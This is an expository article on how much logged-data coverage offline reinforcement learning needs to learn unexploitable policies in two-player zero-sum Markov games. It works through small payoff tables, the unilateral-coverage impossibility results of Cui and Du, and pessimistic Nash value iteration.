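# How much logged data coverage is needed to learn policies robust against adversaries

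## Games, logged data and what it means to be robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn how to act from the payoffs their actions bring. Most such programs learn by trial and error, often over millions of attempts in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns only from a log, a fixed dataset of past situations, actions and results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, lists clinical trials and online education among the uses of offline learning. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student, and experiments on real ones can do harm.

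In the competitive version of the problem, the log records past play between two sides, and the learner must produce a policy that no opponent can exploit, even one who plays in ways that nobody in the log tried. Whether this is possible depends largely on which situations the log contains, a property that theorists call coverage. Stating the question exactly requires some definitions from game theory, a way of measuring coverage, and one result about the easier problem with no opponent.

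### A small game and its value

The usual model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action determines the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The defender tries to maximize the total payoff, and the attacker tries to minimize it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. V(μ, ν) is the expected total payoff from the starting state when the defender follows policy μ and the attacker follows policy ν.

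The smallest interesting case has one state, one step and two actions for each player. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, use these payoffs in a proof that the next section takes up:

| | Attacker plays b1 | Attacker plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defender plays a2 | 0 | 0.75 |

It may help to read each number as the share of rounds that the defender wins.

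A best response is the policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. The defender's best response to an attacker who always plays b2 is a2, which gives a payoff of 0.75. The attacker's best response to a defender who always plays a2 is b1, which lowers the payoff to 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. Here the pair is (a1, b1), because switching to a2 would lower the defender's payoff from 0.25 to 0, and an attacker who switched to b2 would raise it by 0.25. Every game of this kind has an equilibrium, which Cui and Du credit to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. There may be several, but they all produce the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, V*, which is 0.25 in the table.

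For any defender policy μ and any attacker policy ν,

V(μ, best response to μ) ≤ V* ≤ V(best response to ν, ν).

The left half follows from two inequalities, where μ* and ν* are the defender's and attacker's equilibrium policies. The attacker's best response to μ does at least as much damage as ν* does, so V(μ, best response to μ) ≤ V(μ, ν*). The defender's best policy against ν* is μ*, so V(μ, ν*) ≤ V(μ*, ν*) = V*. The right half follows by the same argument with the players exchanged.

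The two distances in this chain measure how exploitable each player is. The defender's exploitability is V* minus V(μ, best response to μ), the amount by which the payoff against the worst opponent falls below the value of the game. The attacker's exploitability is V(best response to ν, ν) minus V*. Their sum is the duality gap, which is zero exactly at equilibrium. V* cancels out of the sum, so the gap can be computed without knowing the value of the game.

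| Defender's policy | Attacker's policy | V(μ, ν) | V(μ, best response) | V(best response, ν) | Defender's exploitability | Attacker's exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 or a2, equally often | b1 or b2, equally often | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| a2 | b2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, a defender who plays each of two actions half the time gets (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 against b1 and (0.50 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625 against b2, so the worst-case attacker plays b1.

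Always playing a2 (bottom row) earns 0.75 against b2, the highest payoff in the game. It is the best response to that attacker, but it is also the defender's most exploitable policy. A good score against a known opponent is therefore weak evidence of robustness, which from here on means low exploitability. A robust policy also need not win often, since the most robust defender in this game can count on winning only a quarter of the rounds.

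### What a log covers

Each record in the log holds a state, the two players' actions, the payoff and the next state. In Cui and Du's setting, an earlier policy for the two players generated the records. The learner may not know that policy, and the players' actions may have been correlated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) assumes even less in the one-player case. The payoffs and next states must come from the real environment, but the data collector may have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially.

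Let d_log(s, a, b) be the probability of finding state s with actions a and b under the distribution that produced the log, and let d_policy(s, a, b) be the probability of the same situation when a chosen pair of policies plays the game. (With several steps, there is one such pair of probabilities for each step.) The coverage ratio is

d_policy(s, a, b) / d_log(s, a, b).

Suppose past play of the small game produced the four joint actions with the probabilities below. In a log of 1,000 rounds, they would appear about 250, 745, 5 and 0 times, respectively.

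| Joint action | d_log | d_policy, both players mixing equally | Ratio | d_policy, equilibrium pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (a1, b2) | 0.745 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| (a2, b2) | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| (a2, b1) | 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

A ratio of 1 means that a situation appears in the log exactly as often as it would under the policies. At a ratio of 50, it appears one-fiftieth as often, so the learner has only about five records of a situation that makes up a quarter of play. A longer log would fix that, but it would not fix an infinite ratio, because a million more rounds from the same source would still include no case of (a2, b1). Where both probabilities are zero, Jiang and Xie follow the convention that the ratio is zero, because missing data about a situation does not hurt a policy that never reaches it.

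The largest ratio over all situations is the coverage coefficient of the policy pair. It is never below 1, since both sets of probabilities add up to one. If it is finite, the log covers the pair. The log above covers the equilibrium pair, with a coefficient of 4, but not the equal mixture. So whether a log is good enough depends on the policy pair, unless the log has full coverage, meaning that every state and joint action has a positive probability.

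Coverage is a property of the distribution that generates the data, and a log is only a sample from it. A situation with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from about 37% of logs with 1,000 records. When a situation is missing from a log, the distribution may never produce it, or this sample may have happened to miss it.

The ratio also compares individual situations rather than whole games. Jiang and Xie show the difference with an environment that has one state and two actions. The policy that produced the log picks at random, and the policy under study always picks the first action. Over ten steps, only one logged game in 1,024 follows the policy under study throughout, so a method that reweights whole games needs a very large log. But every step starts from the same state, and half of the logged steps show the first action, so the coverage ratio is 2.

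### One player: covering one good policy is enough

If the attacker's policy is fixed, the game becomes a Markov decision process, a one-player problem in which the attacker is part of the environment. Early theory for this case required the log to cover every policy the learner might consider. Jiang and Xie illustrate how demanding this is with a branching tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two actions and twenty steps, there are more than a million paths, and however the log is spread over them, the coefficient for at least one path exceeds a million.

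The demand comes from a weakness in the obvious way of learning, which is to estimate the payoff of each option and choose the highest. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two "arms", or options with uncertain payoffs. The steady arm always gives 1/2. The risky arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1/4. Suppose the log holds 999 records of the steady arm and one of the risky arm. With probability 1/4, that single record is a 1. The learner then estimates the risky arm's payoff as 1 and chooses it, so its expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

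The one-in-four chance of a mistake grows with the number of neglected arms. With ten risky arms, each tried once, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 94%. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove more generally that, for any log of 500 or more records, there is a problem of this kind in which the best arm accounts for over 90% of the data and the learner still loses almost 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

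Jin and colleagues call the cause spurious correlation. The learner uses the same data to estimate the arms and to choose among them, so it tends to choose an arm whose average is too high by chance. The highest average is therefore biased upward, even though each arm's average is correct in expectation. Arms with fewer records have larger errors, so the choice often falls on a barely tested arm. In problems with several steps, overestimating a late state also raises the estimates of all the earlier states that lead to it.

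Pessimism is the remedy. The learner subtracts from each estimate a penalty that is large where records are few, and picks the option with the highest result. For K arms, the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use for an arm with n records is

√( log(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is a small tolerated probability of error. With two arms and δ = 0.001, the steady arm's penalty is 0.06 and the risky arm's is 2.04. The adjusted estimates are 0.44 and −1.04, and the learner keeps the steady arm. To overtake it on an unbroken run of wins, the risky arm would need about thirteen in a row, which has a chance of one in 67 million.

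The general argument for why this works follows Jiang and Xie. Suppose the penalties are large enough that every adjusted estimate lies below the arm's true payoff. Then the chosen arm is worth at least its adjusted estimate, which is at least as high as the best arm's because the learner picks the arm with the highest adjusted estimate. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best arm's true payoff and its adjusted estimate. This bound doesn't depend on how much the log contains about the other arms. The same argument works with any arm in place of the best one, so the learner does about as well as any arm with plenty of records.

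The same idea applies to problems with many steps. The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues starts at the last step and works backwards. For each action in each state, it estimates the immediate payoff plus the value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It picks the action with the highest result in each state. They prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The bound therefore depends only on the uncertainty along that path, which they call intrinsic, and they show that no method can remove it.

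This is the sense in which single-policy coverage suffices. If the log covers one good policy, a pessimistic learner finds a policy about as good, without being told which policy the log covers or how well. For problems with a finite number S of states, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of records as roughly

S · C / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² ),

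leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. C is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy and ε is the loss one is willing to accept. The discount factor γ shrinks later payoffs, so that about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Twice the coefficient means twice the records, and half the tolerated loss means four times as many. A matching lower bound rules out any substantially better method. The first analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues had the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) where this one has the third, a difference of a factor of 10,000 when γ is 0.99. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) closed that gap.

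Rashidinejad and colleagues show that copying the most common arm in the log works better than pessimism when the best arm makes up more than half of the log. The expected loss from copying shrinks exponentially with the number of records, while the loss from pessimism shrinks only with the inverse square root of that number. But copying can fail completely when the best arm's share is below half, and the learner seldom knows the share. Pessimism learns more slowly from expert data, but its guarantee also holds on mediocre data.

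Real problems have too many states to count, so the learner must generalise from one to another with a fitted model. Jiang and Xie's survey reports guarantees of the same form for this setting, relative to any policy that the log covers, with a measure of how rich the family of models is in place of the number of states. These guarantees need extra conditions, mainly that the family can represent the value estimates that arise during learning. The single-player theory is in good shape, but its implementation in large systems still relies partly on heuristics. Pessimistic value iteration needs a reliable error bar at every state and action, which is easy to compute for linear models but hard to get for neural networks.

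All of these results assume that the environment does not react to the policy the learner chooses. A policy's payoff then depends only on the situations it visits, so a log that covers those situations contains what the learner needs to evaluate it. With an opponent, the learner needs to estimate V(μ, best response to μ), and the best response may be something that no past attacker did. Suppose a log contains 1,000 rounds of the small game, all of them (a1, b1) with a payoff of 0.25. It covers the equilibrium pair with a coefficient of 1, the best possible, which would be enough with one player. But the log doesn't show what a1 earns against any other action by the opponent, so the learner cannot tell from these rounds alone that a1 is the safe choice.

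## Why records of equilibrium play are not enough

When a log contains only (a1, b1), only some of the missing payoffs matter for finding a robust policy. Cui and Du compare three coverage conditions, which differ in how far from equilibrium play the log's coverage must extend.

### Three coverage conditions

Let (μ*, ν*) be an equilibrium pair.

| Condition | What must have a positive probability in the log's distribution |
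|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | Every situation that (μ*, ν*) can produce |
| Unilateral coverage | Every situation that (μ*, ν) can produce, for any attacker policy ν, and every situation that (μ, ν*) can produce, for any defender policy μ |
| Full coverage | Every state and joint action, at every step |

If a game has several equilibria, the first two conditions need to hold for only one of them. Full coverage implies unilateral coverage, because a log that covers every situation covers every policy pair. Unilateral coverage implies single-policy coverage, because μ* is one of the policies that μ can stand for.

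Each player has infinitely many mixed policies, but Cui and Du show that unilateral coverage can be verified by checking only the deterministic ones, which pick a single action in each state. A mixed policy amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones, so it can reach only situations that at least one of them reaches.

In a one-shot game with a pure equilibrium, where neither player randomises, each coverage condition requires data on a certain number of cells in the payoff table. Suppose each player has ten actions. Single-policy coverage requires only the equilibrium cell. Unilateral coverage requires the ten cells in the equilibrium's row, where the attacker may deviate, and the ten in its column, where the defender may, for a total of 19 because the row and column share the equilibrium cell. Full coverage requires all 100. As the number of actions grows, unilateral coverage requires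 a smaller share of the table. With 100 actions per player, it requires 199 of 10,000 cells.

In a game with several steps, a player who departs from equilibrium can reach states that equilibrium play never visits. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) requires the log to cover every state and joint action that can come up when one player departs and the other does not. The log may omit anything that comes up only when both depart.

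The unilateral coefficient, C*, is the largest coverage ratio over all these one-player departures. If there are several equilibria, C* is the value for the equilibrium where this largest ratio is smallest. C* is finite exactly when the log has unilateral coverage.

### Equilibrium play alone

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) shows that single-policy coverage is not enough by constructing two games that produce the same log. Each player has three actions, and payoffs run from −1 to 1.

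| Game A | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| a3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

| Game B | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a3 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The equilibrium of game A is (a2, b2), where the payoff is 0. The payoff drops to −1 if the defender switches from a2, and rises to 1 if the attacker switches from b2. In game B, the same is true of (a3, b3).

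Now suppose the log contains only (a2, b2) and (a3, b3). Both pairs have a payoff of 0 in both games. The log therefore covers the equilibrium of whichever game produced it, but the learner cannot tell which game that was and must give the same answer for both games.

Let the learner's defender policy play the three actions with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, and let its attacker policy use q1, q2 and q3. In game A, the attacker's best response is b2, which costs the defender 1 whenever the defender is not playing a2. The defender's exploitability is therefore 1 − p2. The attacker's is 1 − q2 by the same reasoning, so

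gap in A = 2 − p2 − q2.

In game B, the best responses are b3 and a3, and

gap in B = p1 + p2 + q1 + q2.

The two gaps add up to 2 + p1 + q1, which is at least 2, so whatever the learner does, its duality gap is at least 1 in one of the games. The largest possible gap in either game is 2.

Copying the log would work if the learner knew that it contained only equilibrium play. Single-policy coverage guarantees only that the log includes an equilibrium, possibly alongside other play. With one player, the ambiguity here would be harmless, because two options with a payoff of 0 are equally good. In a game, two joint actions with the same payoff can differ in what happens when the opponent deviates, and this log doesn't record what happens then.

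In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a version with two actions per player, in which every answer has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of two games. They use it to extend the result to logs that contain only comparisons between pairs of games, not payoffs. In their experiments on simulated tasks, adding records of trivial play to expert demonstrations significantly improved performance. This fits the theory only loosely, because they trained the players with a method designed for cooperative games.

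Game A also shows why the cross is the natural thing to add. Suppose the log contains the five cells in the row of a2 and the column of b2:

| Game A, as recorded | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | ? | −1 | ? |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | ? | −1 | ? |

In the a2 row, the defender never earns less than 0, so the value of the game is at least 0. No defender action earns more than 0 in the b2 column, so the value is at most 0. Together, these bounds prove that (a2, b2) is an equilibrium, whatever the four missing payoffs are. The next section describes algorithms that use this kind of check to learn in noisy, multi-step games.

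### One missing cell

A log might contain most of the cross but not all of it. Cui and Du prove that a single missing cell can be enough to defeat every algorithm. Their proof uses the small game from the previous section and a twin that differs from it in one payoff:

| | Attacker plays b1 | Attacker plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defender plays a2 | 0 or 1, never recorded | 0.75 |

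The log contains the other three joint actions, each with probability 1/3.

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is (a1, b1) and the value is 0.25, as before. If the missing payoff is 1, a2 earns more than a1 against either attack, so the defender plays a2. The attacker's best reply is b2, because b1 would give the defender 1, so the equilibrium is (a2, b2) and the value is 0.75.

The log covers both equilibria, and in each case it lacks only one cell of the cross. That cell would show why it is a mistake for the defender to leave a1 if the missing payoff is 0, or for the attacker to leave b2 if it is 1.

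Let p be the probability that the learner's defender plays a1, and q the probability that its attacker plays b1. Neither p nor q can depend on the missing payoff. Cui and Du leave the short remaining calculation to the reader.

If the missing payoff is 0:

- Against b1, the defender earns 0.25p, so its exploitability is at least 0.25 − 0.25p.
- An opponent who always plays a1 earns 0.25q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.25q, so the attacker's exploitability is at least 0.25 − 0.25q.
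- The duality gap is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q).

If the missing payoff is 1:

- Against b2, the defender earns 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.25p, so its exploitability is at least 0.25p.
- An opponent who always plays a2 earns q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.25q, so the attacker's exploitability is at least 0.25q.
- The duality gap is therefore at least 0.25(p + q).

The two bounds add up to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. The argument does not depend on the number of records, so a longer log would not help. Randomising does not help either, because the same bounds hold on average.

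| Learner's answer | Gap if the missing payoff is 0 | Gap if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| a2 and b2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| a1 and b2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both players mix equally | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mixing equally achieves the bound exactly, so 0.25 is the best guarantee available.

Simple pessimism produces the third row. The defender assumes that the missing payoff is 0 and plays a1, while the attacker assumes that it is 1 and plays b2. Playing a1 guarantees the defender at least 0.25 in either game, but pessimism can't find the highest guarantee here. If the missing payoff is 1, a2 would have guaranteed 0.75.

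The problem remains even if the goal is only a robust defender. The defender's exploitability is 0.25(1 − p) in one game and at least 0.25p in the other, so it is at least 0.125 in one of them.

The example also works in larger games. Cui and Du add defender actions that earn 0 against b1 and b2, and attacker actions that give up 1 against a1 and a2, so neither player wants to use them. With ten actions per player, the log can contain 35 of the 100 joint actions, including 18 of the 19 in the cross, and the bound of 0.25 still holds. Each of the 35 joint actions has a probability of 1/35, so the coverage ratio of every other deterministic departure is at most 35. To extend the example to longer games, it is enough to set the payoffs at all other steps to zero.

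Cui and Du note that the result also holds when the players move in turn. Suppose the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move. If the missing payoff is 0, the attacker answers a2 with b1, and a2 earns nothing. If it is 1, the attacker answers a2 with b2, and a2 earns 0.75. Playing a1 earns 0.25 in both cases. A defender who plays a1 with probability p loses 0.25(1 − p) in the first case and 0.5p in the second, so for any p the loss is at least 1/6 in one of the cases. Seeing the opponent's move does not reveal the payoff of an unrecorded reply. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) likewise identifies unilateral coverage as the minimal condition in extensive-form games, where players move in sequence and may not see everything that has happened, provided the equilibrium is unique.

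### Equilibria that use every action

The cross is small only when the equilibrium uses few actions. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Let a win pay 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and let the defender play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its expected payoffs are

- p − s against rock,
- s − r against paper,
- r − p against scissors.

These three numbers add up to zero, so the smallest is negative unless all three are zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. The same argument applies to the attacker, so in the game's only equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

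Equilibrium play in this game produces all nine joint actions, so single-policy, unilateral and full coverage are the same condition. A large enough log of equilibrium play would in fact suffice, but only because it leaves nothing out. Between this case and the pure one, the size of the cross depends on how many actions the equilibrium mixes:

| Equilibrium of a game with ten actions per player | Single-policy | Unilateral | Full |
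|---|---|---|---|
| Each player uses 1 action | 1 | 19 | 100 |
| Each player mixes 3 actions | 9 | 51 | 100 |
| Each player mixes all 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the case in the middle row, the log must cover three full rows and three full columns of the payoff table, which is 51 cells (30 + 30, minus the 9 where they cross). Unilateral coverage is therefore a much weaker requirement than full coverage in games with a clear best action, but hardly weaker in games where good players have to be unpredictable.

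*Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested learning rock-paper-scissors from logs with missing joint actions. In its method, each player repeatedly learns a best response to the opponent's average past policy, using a reweighted log to simulate the changing opponent. The method was combined with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions by an adjustable penalty. With all nine joint actions in the log, it came close to equilibrium with or without the penalty.

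In another log, player 2 played only rock. If both players are limited to recorded actions, player 1 settles on paper and player 2 on rock. In the full game, this pair has a duality gap of 2, the highest possible. A smaller penalty gave better results here because rock already earns the lowest possible payoff against paper, so player 2 risks nothing by trying an unrecorded action.

With a third log, by contrast, a penalty helped. The researchers gave player 2 a duplicate of rock that appeared in only one round, where it beat scissors. Without a penalty, player 2 learned to play the duplicate every time, so an opponent could win by playing paper. Adding a penalty brought the method close to equilibrium. The right amount of caution therefore depended on payoffs that the logs did not contain, much as in Cui and Du's pair of games. These are toy examples, but Chen and colleagues saw a similar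 problem in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game. They computed near-equilibrium policies using only the moves in partial logs, and these policies were highly exploitable in the full game.

### What "necessary" means here

Learning can succeed even when part of the cross is missing, although later papers often state the result in terms that suggest otherwise. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) states that efficient offline learning in games requires unilateral coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) calls this coverage "necessary and sufficient to provide any meaningful guarantees".

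Suppose we weaken unilateral coverage so that one deterministic departure may be missing. Cui and Du prove that every algorithm then has a gap of at least 0.25 on some game and log that meet the weaker condition. The game may differ between algorithms. For example, an algorithm that always answers (a1, b1) is exactly right when the missing payoff is 0 but wrong when it is 1.

Cui and Du's conclusion that no weaker assumption allows learning holds among conditions that, like theirs, concern only which departures the log covers, but a weaker condition can suffice if it also takes account of the payoffs. For example, if payoffs cannot exceed 1 and the log shows that a1 earns 1 against every attack, then a1 is optimal, and the learner needs no records of the defender's other actions. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, make the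 more general point that a condition that is necessary in the worst case may not be necessary in a particular game. A later section covers the weaker conditions they found. Cui and Du also note in a footnote that other minimal conditions may exist that are neither weaker nor stronger than theirs.

Zhong and colleagues prove a different necessity result, for logs that cover the whole cross but have few records of some cells. They measure how uncertain a log leaves the payoffs of one-player departures. In game A, this measure is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records of the least recorded cell in the cross. They show that for every algorithm, there is a game and a log for which the expected gap is at least a fixed multiple of this uncertainty. So in the worst case, a million records of equilibrium play do not make up for having only ten records of some departure.

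Knowledge from outside the log can sometimes replace a missing record. In Cui and Du's example, suppose the rules of the game guarantee that the payoff at (a2, b1) is at most 0.25. This rules out the twin game and makes (a1, b1) an equilibrium whatever the exact payoff at (a2, b1), so the same three recorded cells are enough.

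## How pessimistic learning uses one-player deviations

With exact payoffs, a learner can confirm an equilibrium by checking one row and one column of the payoff table. But it usually has only noisy averages and doesn't know which row and column to check. Cui and Du address both problems with Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, which extends one-player pessimism to games. For every joint action, it computes a low estimate for choosing the defender's policy and a high estimate for choosing the attacker's.

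### The algorithm step by step

Suppose a game lasts H steps and pays between 0 and 1 at each. It has S states, and the defender and attacker have A and B actions. The learner splits the log at random into H equal parts, one for each step. It then starts at the last step and works backwards, repeating four operations:

1. Count the records n of each state and joint action.
2. Estimate the payoff and the probability of each next state from those records.
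3. Add the estimated payoff to the average value of the next state, then subtract a bonus to get the low estimate. For the high estimate, use the high values of the next states and add the bonus instead.
4. In each state, treat the low estimates as a payoff table and find its equilibrium, then do the same with the high estimates. The two equilibrium payoffs become the state's low and high values, which feed into the step before.

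The defender's policy comes from the low tables and the attacker's from the high tables. Adding the bonus is pessimistic for the attacker, who wants small payoffs. Each table also produces a policy for the other player. The learner discards these extra policies, but the proof uses them.

The bonus is

4H · √( log(HSAB/δ) / n ),

where δ is the tolerated probability of error. It shrinks with the square root of the number of records. It grows with H because a mistake about the next state can affect the payoffs of all the remaining steps. The learner also keeps every estimate between zero and the number of steps left. If a joint action has no records, the bonus is so large that the low estimate is zero and the high estimate is the maximum.

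Splitting the log keeps the errors at one step independent of the values computed for later steps, so a standard error bound applies. Linear programming solves each table efficiently, so the computation is manageable.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* adapts the method to games with a discount factor γ and no last step. The low values start at zero and the high values at their maximum, and the learner repeats the update until both converge. With γ = 0.99 and a million records, this takes about 1,800 rounds. A more careful proof shows that the learner can use the whole log in every round.

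### A table worked by hand

In a simple one-step game, the defender either wins (1) or loses (0), so each true payoff is the defender's probability of winning. This example uses a bonus of 1/√n to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Joint action | True payoff | Records | Average | Bonus | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 0.50 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
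| (a1, b2) | 0.60 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| (a2, b1) | 0.45 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| (a2, b2) | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The true equilibrium is (a1, b1), with a value of 0.50. A learner that relied only on the averages would choose a2, which has a higher average than a1 against both attacks. An attacker could then play b2 and limit the defender's payoff to 0.10.

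In the low table, a1 is better than a2 against both attacks, and the attacker's best reply to a1 is b1. The defender's policy is therefore a1, with a value of 0.45 in that table. In the high table, a2 is better than a1 against both attacks, and the attacker's best reply to a2 is again b1, with a value of 0.62. The learner keeps a1 from the low table and b1 from the high table, and this pair is the true equilibrium.

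Now suppose that this is the second step of a longer game whose first step pays nothing. The log has 100 records of some joint action at the first step. Sixty of them led to the state above and forty to a state worth nothing. The total payoff still lies between 0 and 1, so the same simple bonus will do:

- Low estimate: 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.17
- High estimate: 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.10 = 0.47

The gap between the two estimates has grown from 0.17 to 0.30 because the uncertainty about the first step adds to the remaining uncertainty about the second.

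Cui and Du's own bonus is almost ten times as large for the one-step game with δ = 0.01, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 38,000 records of a single joint action. They chose the constants to make the proof work, so the formula is a poor guide to how much data a practical system needs.

### Why the method works

Let μ̂ be the learned defender policy, and let ν_low be the attacker policy that the low tables produce and the learner discards. The proof assumes that every estimate, before the adjustment, is within one bonus of the true value, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof has three parts.

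**The low value is safe.** The learned policy really does secure at least the low value:

V_low ≤ V(μ̂, best response to μ̂).

ν_low is the attacker's best reply to μ̂ in the low table, so no attacker, including the one who does the most damage in the real game, can push the payoff in that table below V_low. Real payoffs are at least as high as the low estimates, so μ̂ also earns at least V_low against that most damaging attacker in the real game. The same argument then applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

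**The shortfall is at most twice the bonuses.** The defender's exploitability satisfies

V* − V(μ̂, best response to μ̂) ≤ V(μ*, ν_low) − V_low ≤ 2 × (expected total bonus when μ* plays ν_low).

The first inequality holds because the low value is safe and no attacker, including ν_low, can push the payoff of μ* below V*. The second holds because μ̂ is the defender's best reply to ν_low in the low table, so V_low is at least what μ* would earn against ν_low according to the low estimates. This leaves only the gap between the real and estimated payoffs of one pair, (μ*, ν_low). At each step, the low estimate can be too low by up to two bonuses, one for estimation error and one that the learner subtracted on purpose. Adding these up over the steps gives the bound.

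**Coverage keeps the total bonus small.** The policy ν_low depends on the noise in the log and can't be known in advance, so the proof requires coverage of μ* against every attacker policy. If (μ*, ν_low) visits a situation with probability d, the log's distribution produces it with probability at least d/C*, where C* is the unilateral coefficient. A log of n games then has at least roughly nd/C* records of the situation, so the bonus is at most of order √(C*/(nd)). Multiplying by d, the probability of visiting the situation, gives a contribution of at most order √(C*d/n), which is small for rare situations even though their bonuses are large.

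Summed over all situations and steps, the bound on the duality gap is of order

√( C* · S · A · B · H⁵ / n ),

up to logarithmic factors. The next section covers later improvements to this rate.

The attacker's part of the proof is symmetric and uses the bonuses that arise when ν* faces the defender policy from the high tables. In the worked example, the defender's bound is twice the bonus of (a1, b1), or 0.10, and the attacker's is twice the bonus of (a2, b1), or 0.20. The bonus of 1 at (a2, b2) affects neither bound because that pair is played only if both players deviate from the equilibrium.

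### A robust defender needs only half of the cross

Cui and Du assume unilateral coverage and state one guarantee for both players. But the defender's part of the proof uses only pairs in which the defender plays μ*. Records of other defender policies against ν* are used only to find the attacker's policy. On this reading, learning a robust defender alone requires only one-sided coverage, meaning that the log covers μ* against every attacker policy.

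*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (2023) states such a result for the defender alone, in a harder setting where the records come from several sources, each a game that differs randomly from the one of interest. It is enough for the sources together to cover every situation that μ* can meet. The bound on the defender's exploitability includes a term of order H²/√L, where L is the number of sources that cover the least-covered of these situations. More records from the same sources do not reduce this term. Confusingly, the paper calls the defender's half alone "unilateral coverage".

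*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* keeps the low and high calculations separate until the learner assembles the final pair of policies. A learner that only has to produce the defender's policy can therefore skip the high tables.

If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action per player, one-sided coverage requires 10 cells of the payoff table instead of the 19 in the cross. If the equilibrium mixes three actions per player, it requires 30 instead of 51. The saving disappears when the defender has to mix all ten actions.

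*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a similar condition for a single player whose environment may differ somewhat from the one that produced the log. The unknown environment takes the attacker's place. The log has to cover the best robust policy in each possible environment, but again need not cover the player's other policies.

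The pair of games with the unseen payoff at (a2, b1) tests the one-sided reading. Suppose the other three cells have so many records that their bonuses are negligible. Pessimism then leads the defender to play a1 and the attacker to play b2, as in the previous section.

| | Missing payoff is 0 | Missing payoff is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | (a1, b1) | (a2, b2) |
| Does the log cover the equilibrium row? | Yes | No |
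| Exploitability of the defender, playing a1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Does the log cover the equilibrium column? | No | Yes |
| Exploitability of the attacker, playing b2 | 0.50 | 0 |

In each game, the log covers one half of the cross. The player who depends on that half gets an optimal policy, and the other player loses 0.50. This fits the reading of the proof and is consistent with the impossibility result, because one-sided coverage fails in the second game.

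The learner may be unable to tell whether a log has one-sided coverage, because that depends on μ*, which it is trying to find.

The proof also gives a guarantee when the log doesn't cover μ*. The argument still holds if we replace μ* with any other defender policy μ, and V* with the payoff of μ against its worst attacker. So the learned policy is about as robust as the best defender policy whose possible replies are all well recorded. In the second game, always playing a1 is the only such policy, because any policy that sometimes plays a2 could meet the unrecorded reply b1.

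Records of the defender's alternatives against ν* are still useful, even to someone who cares only about the defender. The attacker's calculation gives an upper bound on the value of the game, so the defender's exploitability is at most

V_high − V_low.

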